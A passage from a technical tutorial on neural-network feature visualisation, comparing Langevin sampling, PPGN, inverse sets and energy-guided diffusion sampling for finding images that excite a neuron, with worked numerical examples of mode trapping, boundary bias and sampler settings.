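Jiang and colleagues argue that their sampler, unlike repeated optimisation, is guaranteed to explore the whole space of activating images, though with no precise limit on how long this takes. In theory, this is true of a correctly set up Langevin sampler. *Learning Latent Space Energy-Based Prior Model* (2020) explains that exact convergence takes infinitely many infinitely small steps, and approximates it with a fixed number of steps, such as 20.

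The edge detector shows why the missing time limit matters. The total f(x) + λR(x) is 8 at either best image. Every path between them passes through an image whose two pixels are equal, where the total is at most 0, its value at flat grey. The noise therefore has to push the image through a drop of at least 8 before the chain can change modes. The typical waiting time grows roughly in proportion to exp(8/T), which is about 55 at T = 2, 3,000 at T = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at T = 0.1. At the lowest of these temperatures, a chain will in practice stay in the first mode it reaches.

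Temporarily raising the temperature can help the chain leave a mode. Jiang and colleagues report that the images become noisy, then settle into different natural-looking ones once the original settings are restored, and that in practice this allows thorough exploration. We should discard images sampled at the higher temperature, because they come from a different density. We also can't treat how often each mode appears after cooling as its probability, because that frequency depends on how quickly the chain cooled.

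Some modes are hard to find even when no region of very low probability density separates them from the rest. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics*, studied mixtures in which one broad distribution surrounds several narrow ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, a chain starting in the broad distribution is unlikely to reach any of the narrow ones unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

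Another test used a mixture of three distributions in 100 dimensions. The broad distribution had 20% of the probability, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 3 in every dimension. The two narrow ones each had 40% and a variance of 1, with means of 1 and −1 in every dimension. Chains that started in the broad distribution reached neither narrow one in a million steps, even though the narrow ones together held 80% of the probability.

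A typical sample from the broad distribution is about 20 from the centre of either narrow one, while the narrow distribution's samples are about 10 from it. At a distance of 20, the broad distribution dominates the gradient, so almost nothing guides the chain toward either narrow one.

A neuron's density need not have this shape, but an L2 prior can produce something similar. Where a neuron's output is zero, its gradient is usually zero too, so only the prior shapes the density. If the images that excite the neuron occupy small, isolated areas within a large region like this, a chain may run for a very long time without reaching them. A CaffeNet-sized image has more than a thousand times as many dimensions as the test.

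Cheng and colleagues found the narrow distributions within 1,000 steps by sampling the dimensions in groups of ten, with each group conditional on those already drawn. This approach is hard to use in LDAM because getting the correct probabilities for the first patch of an image would require averaging over every possible way of completing the rest.

Even when a chain moves freely between modes, how often it visits each one depends on the mode's width as well as its peak activation. Suppose one mode has a peak total of 10 and another has a peak of 9, but the second is 10% wider in each of 100 directions. At T = 1, the first mode's higher peak favours it by a factor of 2.7, but the second's greater width outweighs this with a factor of about 14,000. Nearly all the samples will come from the second mode, so a rarely sampled mode may still contain the image that excites the neuron most.

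### Good-looking images from short chains

A realistic image is weak evidence that a chain has run long enough. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained so that their output acts as the log-probability of an image, up to a constant. Earlier work had produced realistic samples from such networks with short Langevin runs. When the chains ran for much longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic. The realistic images were intermediate samples, produced before the chains reached the images the networks rated as most probable.

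They trace much of the behaviour to the balance between gradient and noise. If the gradient is much stronger, the chain behaves like gradient descent on the negative log-probability, and if it is much weaker, the image wanders at random. For images 32 pixels square with values from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.015 per step worked well. Noise of this size alone would typically take about 4,400 steps to move a pixel by 1, so a few hundred steps may not be enough. To train a network whose long-run samples stayed realistic, they needed about 20,000 steps per update when chains started from noise, but only 500 when each chain continued from an earlier one.

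Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, then deliberately used short chains of 5 to 100 steps, starting from random noise. Chains from different starts tended to get trapped in different modes. The starting noise influenced the result so strongly that gradually changing one starting image into another also gradually changed the final face, much as changing a generator's latent code would.

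These networks had been trained to model images, unlike the neurons of a classifier, so the step counts do not transfer directly. The warning still applies because LDAM ends its burn-in when the activation becomes stable, which can happen long before the chain has left its first mode. The second study also suggests running many short chains from different starts as a practical compromise. These can reveal more modes than one long chain that is stuck, but we shouldn't treat the share of chains in each mode as its probability.

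### A class score can rise without affecting the classification

LDAM's case studies all sample from class scores before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem with these scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but it changes each score's gradient and therefore the images LDAM generates.

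Suppose a network with only two classes gives a photograph a score of 5 for fireboat and 3 for lifeboat, so the probability of fireboat is 88%. If we add ten times the proportion of blue pixels to both scores, this probability and every other classification stay the same. But LDAM would now fill its fireboat pictures with blue, although blue doesn't make the network any more likely to classify an image as a fireboat.

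Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of ordinary classifiers look meaningful because their scores happen to model the distribution of images in each class. When they trained classifiers to model this distribution more closely, the gradients became more structured. They regard activation maximisation as a biased way of sampling from this hidden model, and doubt that the method can explain much about classification. This matters for the claim about parameter averaging, since a change in the pictures may come from a change in g(x) that has no effect on accuracy.

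When a network confuses two classes, sampling from the difference between their scores solves this particular problem, because g(x) cancels. Internal neurons don't have the problem in this form, since adding a function to their activations would generally change what the later layers compute.

### Using LDAM on an internal neuron

Jiang and colleagues state that LDAM is not limited to output neurons or fully trained ones. The mathematics supports this, but none of their case studies tests it on an internal neuron.

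The discriminator will probably need to change. An internal neuron may respond to only a small part of the image, and the prior alone determines the pixels outside it. With an L2 penalty, those pixels average out to grey, but a discriminator trained on whole photographs may fill them with scenery or complete an object that the neuron doesn't detect. One reasonable change is to sample only the part that affects the neuron and train the discriminator on crops of the same size. A set of samples made with the L2 penalty alone is also worth keeping.

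### Checking a run

Before using LDAM on a suspect neuron, we should test it on a first-layer filter and record β, σ, γ and the prior weights. We can then halve β and multiply σ by √2, which leaves the temperature unchanged if the gradients aren't rescaled. If the samples become noticeably more or less varied, either the original steps were too large or one of the chains hasn't run long enough.

Running several chains, perhaps ten, from different noise makes trapped chains easier to notice. We plot each chain's activation against the step number and discard the part where it is still rising or falling. The remaining traces should fluctuate around similar levels. If one chain settles at 10 and another at 16, they have not yet explored the same images.

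Two chains can have similar activations but produce different images. In the edge example, one chain could stay near (4, −4) and another near (−4, 4), and both traces would stay around 16. We therefore also need to compare the images, and the simplest way is to compare each chain's average activations in the neuron's layer. If these averages differ by much more than the error expected from correlated samples, the chains are probably in different modes, and we should show their images separately.

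Some chains should start from photographs, including ones that excite the neuron only moderately. If such a chain keeps showing suspension bridges while every chain from noise shows dogs, the noise starts may have missed a mode, or the chain may have kept the bridge from its starting image. Rerunning the chain from the same photograph with the neuron's gradient switched off helps distinguish these explanations. If the bridge then disappears, the neuron's gradient was helping to maintain it.

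If all the chains agree, a missed mode is less likely but still possible, as the 100-dimensional test showed. If photographs reveal a kind of image that no chain started from noise reaches, longer runs in pixel space may be less useful than a sampler with a learned model of natural images.

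## Sampling inside a learned image model

Langevin sampling in pixel space can produce noise-like images for a very long time, and a small change to the pixels rarely turns one object into another. Sampling through a trained image model reduces both problems, because the model tends to produce natural images and a small change to its latent code can alter a whole scene. However, the model's biases affect every sample.

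Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) add a learned prior to DGN-AM's search through codes. The inverse-set method produces images spread across a chosen range of activations. Energy-guided diffusion sampling (May 2026) steers a diffusion model with the gradient of a neuron or feature.

### PPGN: a learned prior on the code

DGN-AM judges a code by little more than its length, and its searches tend to end at the same kind of picture. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the length penalty with a prior learned from the codes of real photographs. With the terms in the same order as in the general step from the first section, PPGN's update is

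new h = h + ε₁ · ∇log C(G(h)) + ε₂ · (A(h) − h) + noise with standard deviation ε₃

As in DGN-AM, h is the code and G(h) is the picture generated from it. C(G(h)) is the probability of the chosen class for that picture. An internal neuron has no class probability, so its activation must replace log C.

A is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from codes. The difference A(h) − h therefore points from an unusual code towards more common ones. This difference divided by the noise variance σ² approximates the gradient of the log-density of real codes. PPGN includes the factor 1/σ² in ε₂.

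For example, suppose one number in the code follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. When noise with variance 1 is added, the best possible denoiser multiplies each value by 4/(4 + 1), so it moves 5 to 4. The estimated gradient is −1, while the true gradient at 5 is −5/4, or −1.25. With noise of variance 0.01, the estimate is −1.247.

The first term uses the log-probability, although most earlier work used the score before softmax. The *Supplementary materials for Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017) argue that the sampling formula requires the log-probability. They suggest that earlier researchers got poor pictures from the plain probability because its gradient nearly vanishes when the probability is small. At a probability of 0.001, that gradient is a thousandth of the log-probability's. *Feature Visualization* instead attributes the poor pictures to the search lowering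 the scores of rival classes. The log-probability also avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret raised, because adding the same function to every class score leaves it unchanged.

### Where PPGN's variety comes from

Nguyen and colleagues tried several denoisers. One worked directly on pixels, but the images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. With a separate autoencoder for the codes, sampling moved faster, but the images looked much like DGN-AM's. They got the best results by using the generator, G, as half of the denoiser. G turns the code into a picture, and the other half, the encoder that supplied the codes for training G, turns the picture back into a code.

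In the version with the best images, ε₁ was 1, ε₂ was 10⁻⁵ and ε₃ was 10⁻¹⁷. The activations in a code average about 10, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps at most about 16 significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹⁷ to a number near 10 leaves it unchanged. The corresponding temperature, ε₃²/(2ε₁), is 5 × 10⁻³⁵.

So the noise can hardly explain the variety. The prior term is a better candidate, because DGN-AM, which used the same tiny noise but no learned prior, often gave the same image after many steps. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a proper sampler needs noise, but they found that larger amounts often made the images worse without making them change faster. They also left out samples with a class probability below 0.97 when displaying samples for a class. PPGN is useful for finding different kinds of image that excite a neuron, but the number of samples of each kind isn't an estimate of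 that kind's probability.

Plug & Play Generative Networks (PPGN) sampled images for an internal neuron of AlexNet, number 196 in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), which earlier researchers had labelled a face detector. The samples included several types of human face, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Another showed something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The samples that barely resemble faces are the most useful for debugging, because they suggest that a rough arrangement of parts may be enough to excite the neuron. However, PPGN doesn't control the activation of its images, so we need to measure how strongly the house excites the neuron compared with a real face.

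A learned prior doesn't rule out meaningless images either. When Nguyen and colleagues steered PPGN with an image-captioning network, some images matched the caption well according to that network but were unrecognisable to people. The generator also produced poor images of people and giraffes, which are not categories in its training set.

PPGN can keep part of a photograph fixed while generating the rest. Nguyen and colleagues covered a 100×100-pixel patch of a 227×227-pixel photograph, restored the uncovered pixels at every step, and let the search fill the gap for a chosen class. The filling usually made sense but often didn't line up with its surroundings. Adding a penalty for mismatched pixels improved the alignment. The same method could be used to debug a misclassified photograph by filling a suspicious region while maximising an internal neuron, but they tested it only on classes,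 so this use would need its own checks.

### Inverse sets: choosing the activation in advance

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán define the inverse set of a neuron as all natural-looking images x, with valid pixel values, for which

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂

The user chooses the two limits. Even a linear neuron can have very different images in its inverse set. If f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the dark image (0.5, 0) and the white image (1, 1) both produce an activation of 1.

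A deep network's inverse set is too complicated to write down, so they look for n images that lie in the band and differ as much as possible:

maximise Σ ‖E(G(cᵢ)) − E(G(cⱼ))‖² over all pairs of codes, with every f(G(cᵢ)) between z₁ and z₂

G is PPGN's generator, and E is the CaffeNet encoder that DGN-AM used. The method compares the encoder's descriptions of the pictures because pixel distances are too sensitive to small changes. When it compared the codes directly, some numbers in the codes became extreme and the pictures had large white patches.

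Optimising hundreds of codes together is slow and needs too much memory, so they use a shortcut:

1. Pass ten random images through E to get ten starting codes.
2. Adjust the codes to push their pictures apart, with a penalty on activations that are too low. The penalty weight starts at 10 and grows tenfold after every 100 steps.
3. Stop as soon as all ten pictures are in the band. These are the seeds.
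4. Take one gradient step that pushes the ten pictures away from each other and from the previous ten. Keep the new pictures that are in the band.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough pictures.

The penalty pulls a picture's activation toward the middle of the band, which gives later steps room to move in both directions. It also brings pictures back when their activation has fallen too far. The printed algorithm checks only the lower limit, so an implementation should also reject pictures whose activation exceeds z₂.

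The push-apart term increases variety most when the starting codes are similar. In one test, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán started all the codes for the volcano neuron from the same random values. The pictures were nearly identical without the term and varied noticeably with it.

Finding ten seeds took about 400 gradient steps, or four to six minutes on a workstation graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Another 490 pictures took about 85 more steps. For a set of 100, the shortcut needed fewer than 435 steps in total, compared with about 13,000 for optimising all the codes together, and the researchers judged the results similar by eye. They call PPGN very slow but don't give running times for it.

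### Coverage, frequency and the diversity score

To compare the two methods, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán generated 500 pictures with each and measured the average distance between their descriptions in E:

| Output neuron | Inverse set | PPGN |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The inverse-set pictures score 16% to 22% higher, but their method would be expected to win because it maximises squared distances in the same space used to calculate the score. A fairer test would measure distances with a different network, or have people count the distinct kinds of image. The PPGN pictures were also not restricted to the same activation band.

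A high average distance doesn't guarantee good coverage. If every image in an inverse set fell somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, ten images spaced evenly along it would be 0.41 apart on average, while five at 0 and five at 1 would be 0.56 apart despite missing everything in between. With squared distances the gap widens, to 0.23 against 0.56. Stopping as soon as the seeds enter the band may therefore improve coverage as well as save time.

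We can't use pictures that have been pushed apart to estimate how often each kind occurs, however many kinds they cover. Suppose 95% of the natural images in a band show dogs and 5% show bridges. The method might return equal numbers of each, because that keeps the pictures far apart. This helps us notice the bridges, but to estimate how often they excite the neuron, we should count photographs in the same band.

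### A face neuron at two levels of activation

The main advantage of inverse sets is control over the activation. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled unit 197 in CaffeNet's conv5 layer at two activation ranges. Most pictures showed human faces at activations from 170 to 200, while dog faces with fur appeared at 260 to 300. Unit 197 is probably the same neuron as PPGN's number 196, since Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán count from one.

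The researchers conclude that the neuron prefers furry faces to bare ones. The pictures fit this conclusion, but dogs also differ from people in their snouts and ears. The researchers also showed only ten of the 500 pictures from each band. Photographs of bearded people and short-haired dogs would help separate the effect of fur from that of the other differences.

For diagnosis, the lower band can matter more than the higher one. If a network misclassifies a portrait that gives this neuron an activation of 185, an image made by maximising the activation would probably show a dog and suggest the wrong explanation. Images sampled from the band between 170 and 200 show what the neuron responds to at the activation level where the error occurred.

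They also sampled the volcano neuron in six activation bands. Pictures with higher activations contained more lava and smoke, and some showed lava flowing through water with no volcano. This pattern could lead to false positives, so a natural follow-up would be to test the neuron on photographs of lava without a volcano.

The same method can require two neurons to have activations within chosen ranges at once. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán required an activation of 260 to 300 for the face neuron and 40 to 50 for the toilet seat output neuron, and got pictures with a face in the middle. Someone could use this to look for images that activate both a suspect internal neuron and the output neuron for the wrong class. Such an image would show that the two can be active together, but not that the internal neuron raises the class score.

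### The smallest change to natural images

An inverse set contains only images whose activation is within the band, so it excludes an image that falls just outside. Zhou and colleagues replace these limits with a requirement on the average. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while having an average activation of at least m.

As in the comparison with prompt-based methods, KL(q‖n) measures how far a density q departs from natural images n. The answer is the density introduced there, q*(x) = n(x) · exp(βf(x)) / Z, with β of zero or more. Z is the average of exp(βf(x)) over natural images. Taking logarithms gives

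log(q*(x)/n(x)) = βf(x) − log Z

Now split log(q/n) into log(q/q*) + log(q*/n) and average over images from q:

KL(q‖n) = KL(q‖q*) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z

Because KL(q‖q*) can't be negative and the average activation must be at least m, every allowed q departs from natural images by at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that the average activation under q* is exactly m, then q* departs by exactly this amount, and no allowed q is closer to natural images. The average rises with β, so the right β is easy to find by trial. If natural images already average m or more, β is zero and q* is simply the distribution of natural images.

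### Why a hard threshold distorts the picture

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for suspension bridges, 20 for dog faces and 0 for everything else. We can reach an average activation of 12 either by keeping only images above 5 or by using q*, which needs a β of about 0.217:

| | Activation | Natural images | Threshold at 5 | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
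| Suspension bridges | 10 | 8% | 80% | 22% |
| Dog faces | 20 | 2% | 20% | 49% |
| Average activation | | 1.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Departure from natural images | | 0 | 2.30 | 1.46 |

Most images above the threshold are bridges, which are common but excite the neuron only half as much as dog faces do. Strong responses are rare, so samples cluster just above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of distortion boundary bias. For instance, if natural images become exponentially rarer above a threshold and exceed it by 2 units on average, 39% of those above it lie within 1 unit of it. Weighting the same images by exp(0.25f) reduces that share to 22%.

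Thresholds can also be unstable. Raising one slightly removes every image that was just above it, and the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one becomes infinite, however few images disappear. KL divergence may therefore overstate the instability. Zhou and colleagues also measured total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. When they raised the target average by 0.08 in a two-dimensional toy example, the thresholded distribution changed by 0.017 to 0.035 and q* by 0.013 to 0.019, with the clearest differences at higher activations.

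The soft version also has drawbacks. In the table, 29% of the images from q* don't excite the neuron at all, because including them keeps q* closer to the natural distribution. q* also makes dog faces more than twice as common as bridges, while the threshold preserves the natural ratio of four bridges to every dog face. If we want to know which natural images exceed a certain activation, and in what proportions, the threshold gives the right answer by definition.

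Sampling from a narrow band of activations, with a lower and an upper limit, avoids much of the boundary problem because every image in the band has nearly the same activation. This is useful for studying an error that occurs at a known activation. The soft version is better for showing generally how weighting images by the neuron's activation changes the mix of natural images, especially if we repeat it with several values of β.

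### Energy-guided diffusion sampling

Zhou and colleagues approximate q* with a method they call EnergyDPS, short for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. It uses an existing diffusion model and needs no further training:

1. Start with an image x of pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on x to get u, the direction in which noisy images become more probable.
3. Estimate the finished image as x̂ = (x + (1 − a)u)/√a. The number a is close to 0 for pure noise and reaches 1 for a clean image.
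4. Combine x, x̂ and a little fresh noise to make a slightly cleaner image.
5. Run x̂ through the network under study, then backpropagate from f(x̂) through that network and the diffusion model to x.
6. Multiply this gradient by β and a step size, and add it to the cleaner image.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.

If a is 0.25, a pixel value is 0.6 and u is −0.6 for that pixel, the estimated final value is (0.6 − 0.45)/0.5, or 0.3. The network under study processes this estimate because its response to the noisy image would mean little.

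Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion process can sample exactly from q*, but only with a correction that normally can't be calculated. The correction depends on the average of exp(βf) over all the finished images that could follow from the current noisy one. EnergyDPS instead uses the neuron's activation on the single estimate x̂. Early in the process, this estimate can be a blur of several possible images. If the final image could be either a dog or a bridge, the blur may excite the neuron less than either image would, and its gradient may be a poor guide to both. A separate network could learn the correction, but it would have to be retrained for every neuron and every β.

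Their experiments also depart from q* by switching the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, to avoid oversteering. This is sensible if the aim is a clear picture at a chosen activation, but the proportions of different images in the output no longer follow the formula.

### The test on DINOv3

The main test of EnergyDPS is the comparison described earlier with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 DINOv3 features. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which Zhou and colleagues trained on one layer of a convolutional DINOv3 using a million ImageNet photographs. They picked the features at random from those with high activations. They defined a feature's activation for a whole image as 30% of its highest value at any position plus 70% of its average positive value. They adjusted each method to match the four photographs that activated the feature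 most.

Two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM, gave these averages, where higher is better:

| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |

EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost equally on NRQM. Both measures give higher scores to natural-looking pictures, which diffusion models learn to produce. A realistic picture of something irrelevant to the feature could also score well, so these results are weak evidence of whether the pictures explain the feature.

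The blinded ratings are more informative. The raters were the four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. Each rater saw four pictures at a time, described what the pictures had in common and rated how clearly they showed it on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
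| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score. The published human averages given earlier (2.92, 1.92 and 1.95) differ slightly from the averages of the individual scores (2.88, 2.02 and 1.79). EnergyDPS ranks first in both sets, but the second-place method changes.

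With only four people, one person's scores can change the result a lot. Person 3 gave MACO almost the lowest possible score throughout, and without this person, EnergyDPS's lead over MACO falls from 0.86 to 0.30. Its lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent. The AI ratings point the same way, but they can't replace a larger group of people for measuring what people understand.

The raters also judged only whether the pictures shared a clear concept. If the diffusion model had added grass to all four pictures, "grass" could have earned a rating of 4 even if the feature didn't respond to grass. The prediction tasks in the studies of MACO and VITAL are closer to what someone debugging a network needs. Zhou and colleagues left the top photographs out of the ratings, so we don't know whether the synthetic pictures were clearer than the photographs.

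### Single neurons and the cost of sampling

All 100 test cases were sparse autoencoder features. For single neurons, Zhou and colleagues show one example, in which the top photographs had little in common and the pictures from all three methods were mixed or looked like textures. They attribute this to superposition. A good sampler should return varied pictures for a polysemantic neuron, though, so grouping the samples, as with LDAM, is worth trying before giving up on the neuron.

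Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that a network responds to, so the earlier checks for patterns a generator can't produce apply here too.

EnergyDPS is also slower and uses more memory than pixel optimisation, because each of its many denoising steps needs a gradient through two networks. It makes sense to use it only for the few neurons or features that rank highest for an error. As with LDAM's discriminator, a useful control is to sample without the neuron, here by repeating some runs with the same random noise and β set to zero. Comparing the neuron's activation on both versions shows how much the guided changes matter.

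## One neuron under all three methods: what each shows and misses

We never have a complete list of the images that excite a real neuron, so when two methods disagree, it's hard to tell which one is misleading. If we invent a neuron, we can write the list first and then work out what each method would return.

Suppose every natural image belongs to one of five kinds, and all images of a kind give the neuron the same activation:

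| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share of the neuron's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like texture | 0.0001% | 12 | 0.003% |
| Dog faces | 1% | 6 | 13% |
| Human faces | 4% | 5 | 43.5% |
| Round clocks | 5% | 4 | 43.5% |
| Everything else | 89.9999% | 0 | 0% |

The last column is each kind's share times its activation, divided by the sum of these products for all five kinds (0.46). The texture excites the neuron most but contributes almost nothing to its activation on ordinary photographs, because only one in a million contains it. Human faces and clocks account for 87% of the activation.

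In real networks, too, strength and frequency do not always match. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside Stable Diffusion at different denoising steps. For one of its four main examples, the strongest visualisation came from a stage at which the feature was less often active.

### Direct maximisation returns the texture

If an end-to-end search with a weak image prior finds the highest maximum, it returns the texture, which is what excites the neuron most. We need to know this if somebody might feed the network specially designed images, but it explains very few errors on ordinary photographs.

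Strengthening the prior changes which kind of image scores highest. Suppose R is the natural logarithm of a kind's share of natural images, so that common kinds score higher. The total f + λR is then highest for the texture when λ is below 0.65, for dog faces between 0.65 and 0.72, for human faces between 0.72 and 1.6, and for "everything else" above that. Clocks do not score highest at any λ, so a search for the single best image always misses them.

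*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that networks process feature visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, so the texture may not produce its activation of 12 in the same way that a dog face produces 6. A single optimised picture can also combine several kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues developed multifaceted visualisation partly because earlier methods produced inappropriate mixtures of colours, object parts and scales. For our neuron, this might look like a dog with a clock face, unlike any photograph in the collection.

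### One maximum can hide a tolerance

Maximisation can also hide variety within one kind of image, even in early layers. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) show this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using a model of a complex cell from the brain's visual cortex. The cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In the model, every position of the bands gives at least 80% of the maximum activation, but one position activates the cell slightly more than the rest. Four of six ordinary searches ended at that position, which makes the cell look much more selective than it is.

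To reveal the tolerance, they optimised a batch of pictures together and rewarded a larger minimum distance between any two, since a high average distance doesn't guarantee good coverage. They increased the reward as far as they could while keeping the average activation at 90% of the maximum in real networks.

They applied this to all 256 channels of a layer in VGG-19, a 2014 classifier. The smallest distance between pictures grew by a factor of between two and 100. A network with the same architecture but random weights showed much less tolerance, so VGG-19 had learned its tolerance in training. Some channels responded to a texture wherever it appeared, while others responded only to a shape in a particular place but tolerated changes in its size or colour.

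If every picture had to reach 90% of the invented neuron's maximum activation, the cut-off would be 10.8 and only variants of the texture would remain. If we excluded the texture and used the dog faces' activation as the maximum, the cut-off would be 5.4, which still excludes human faces. This kind of search is good at showing which variations keep the neuron near its maximum activation, but finding weaker modes requires a lower cut-off.

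### The generator and the top photographs agree on dogs

Suppose we search with a generator that can draw neither the texture nor clocks. The strongest image it can produce is a dog face, with an activation of 6. The picture is recognisable and the neuron responds to it, but the search misses the texture, which is the strongest stimulus, and clocks, which are one of the two most important natural ones.

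A typical collection of 1,000 photographs contains ten dog faces, 40 human faces, 50 clocks and 900 other images. The nine that activate the neuron most are all dog faces. This matches the generator's result but doesn't confirm it, because both methods found only the strongest activators among the natural-looking images available to them. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same misleading agreement for the cardoon neuron.

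A larger collection does not solve the problem. Among 1.3 million photographs, we would expect one or two examples of the texture, then about 13,000 dog faces before the first human face. The first clock would come after about 65,000 photographs.

We can also sample from the original 1,000 photographs, drawing each with probability proportional to exp(activation). About 44% of the draws are human faces, 30% dog faces, 20% clocks and 7% other images. This needs no image generator, but it can't find anything missing from the collection. The proportions also depend on the exponent. Zhou and colleagues point out that, as the exponent grows, this kind of weighting concentrates on the few strongest examples. If we multiply the activations by five first, dog faces make up 97% of the draws.

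A recognisable picture may not excite the neuron. When Zhou and colleagues used DEXTER to search for a prompt for one DINOv3 feature, the best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They tested only one feature, but the result is a good reason to record the activation before interpreting any generated picture.

### Sampling gives a mixture that depends on the settings

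An ideal sampler with an accurate model of natural images would draw each kind in proportion to its share × exp(β · activation). For human faces at β = 1, this is 0.04 × e⁵, or about 5.94. The total for all five kinds is 13.76, so human faces make up 43% of the samples. Different values of β give different mixtures:

| Kind of image | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like texture | 0.02% | 1% | 27% | 91% |
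| Dog faces | 10% | 29% | 34% | 6% |
| Human faces | 25% | 43% | 30% | 3% |
| Round clocks | 19% | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 46% | 7% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, sampling reveals human faces and clocks, which do not appear in the top nine photographs. At β = 2, the same neuron looks like a texture detector. Both sets of samples are valid, but we need to know β to interpret them.

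The samples are just as sensitive to errors in the image model. If the model gave the texture a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the texture would make up 92% of the samples at β = 1. Nobody can measure the frequency of such rare images accurately from an ordinary collection.

A real feature studied by Zhou and colleagues changed similarly with activation. At lower activations, the generated pictures mainly showed green surfaces and line markings, like those of a tennis court. At higher activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest activations could therefore miss the court. This is one illustrative case, as is the face neuron that favoured people at one activation level and dogs at a higher one.

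The number of samples matters too. At β = 1, four independent samples have a 41% chance of including no clocks and only about a 4% chance of all showing the same kind of image. It takes 14 samples to bring the chance of seeing no clocks below 5%.

This affects how we should read a pilot test in which GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set of four EnergyDPS pictures showed a shared concept. Zhou and colleagues report an average rating of 2.24 out of 4 for 100 random neurons and 2.90 for 100 sparse autoencoder features, and take the difference as evidence that single neurons mix several concepts. Even a perfect sampler would probably score badly on our invented neuron, because its four pictures would rarely share one concept.

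### Sampling inside the limited generator

If we sample with the generator that can't draw clocks or the texture, and assume it draws the remaining kinds of image in their natural proportions, about 55% of the samples at β = 1 are human faces, 37% are dog faces and 8% are other images. Sampling therefore reveals the human faces that maximising with the same generator missed. But neither changing β nor running the sampler for longer will produce a clock.

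Picture quality alone may not reveal that an image model was trained on too narrow a range of images. Zhou and colleagues replaced their general diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces and repeated the test on 100 features. One quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but the other barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. A face-only model can still produce a clear, realistic picture for a neuron that responds to clocks. Comparing the neuron's activation on that picture with its activation on clock photographs would show that the picture was missing something.

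### Comparing the methods

Running time and memory use depend heavily on the implementation, but Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on the same graphics card, an Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. MACO took 48 seconds per picture and about 8 GB, EnergyDPS 96 seconds and 14 GB, and DiffExplainer 217 seconds and 26 GB. Searching all of ImageNet for photographs took 4,252 seconds (about 71 minutes), but one pass through the collection can record the activations of many neurons. Shared among 100 neurons, the search takes about 43 seconds each.

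The simpler methods work better on early layers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* obtained clear pictures from the early layers of Stable Diffusion by direct optimisation, before adding its full set of regularisers. Optimisation has fewer layers to backpropagate through there, and the patterns are simple enough not to need a learned image prior. EnergyDPS had the best picture-quality scores at both an earlier and a later layer of DINOv3, but those scores don't measure whether the pictures are accurate.

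The table separates sampling in pixel space from sampling in a learned image model, because their weaknesses are so different.

| | End-to-end | GAN-based | Sampling in pixel space | Sampling in an image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level detail | Good with a light penalty; smoothing removes some of it | Poor, since the generator supplies most of the detail | Good with an L2 penalty; a discriminator reduces it | Poor, since the image model supplies most of the detail |
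| Recognisability | Often low; better with reference photographs | Usually high | Low without a discriminator | Usually high |
| Several modes | Needs different starts or a term for variety | Usually finds one | Possible, but chains get stuck | Possible for modes that the model can draw |
| Control of activation level | Can stop at a chosen level | Can stop at a chosen level | Indirect, through temperature | A band sets limits for each picture; β sets the average |
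| Early layers and half-trained networks | Well suited to both | Usable, but the generator may not fit | Suitable in theory; little evidence for internal neurons | Some evidence for early layers; little for half-trained networks |
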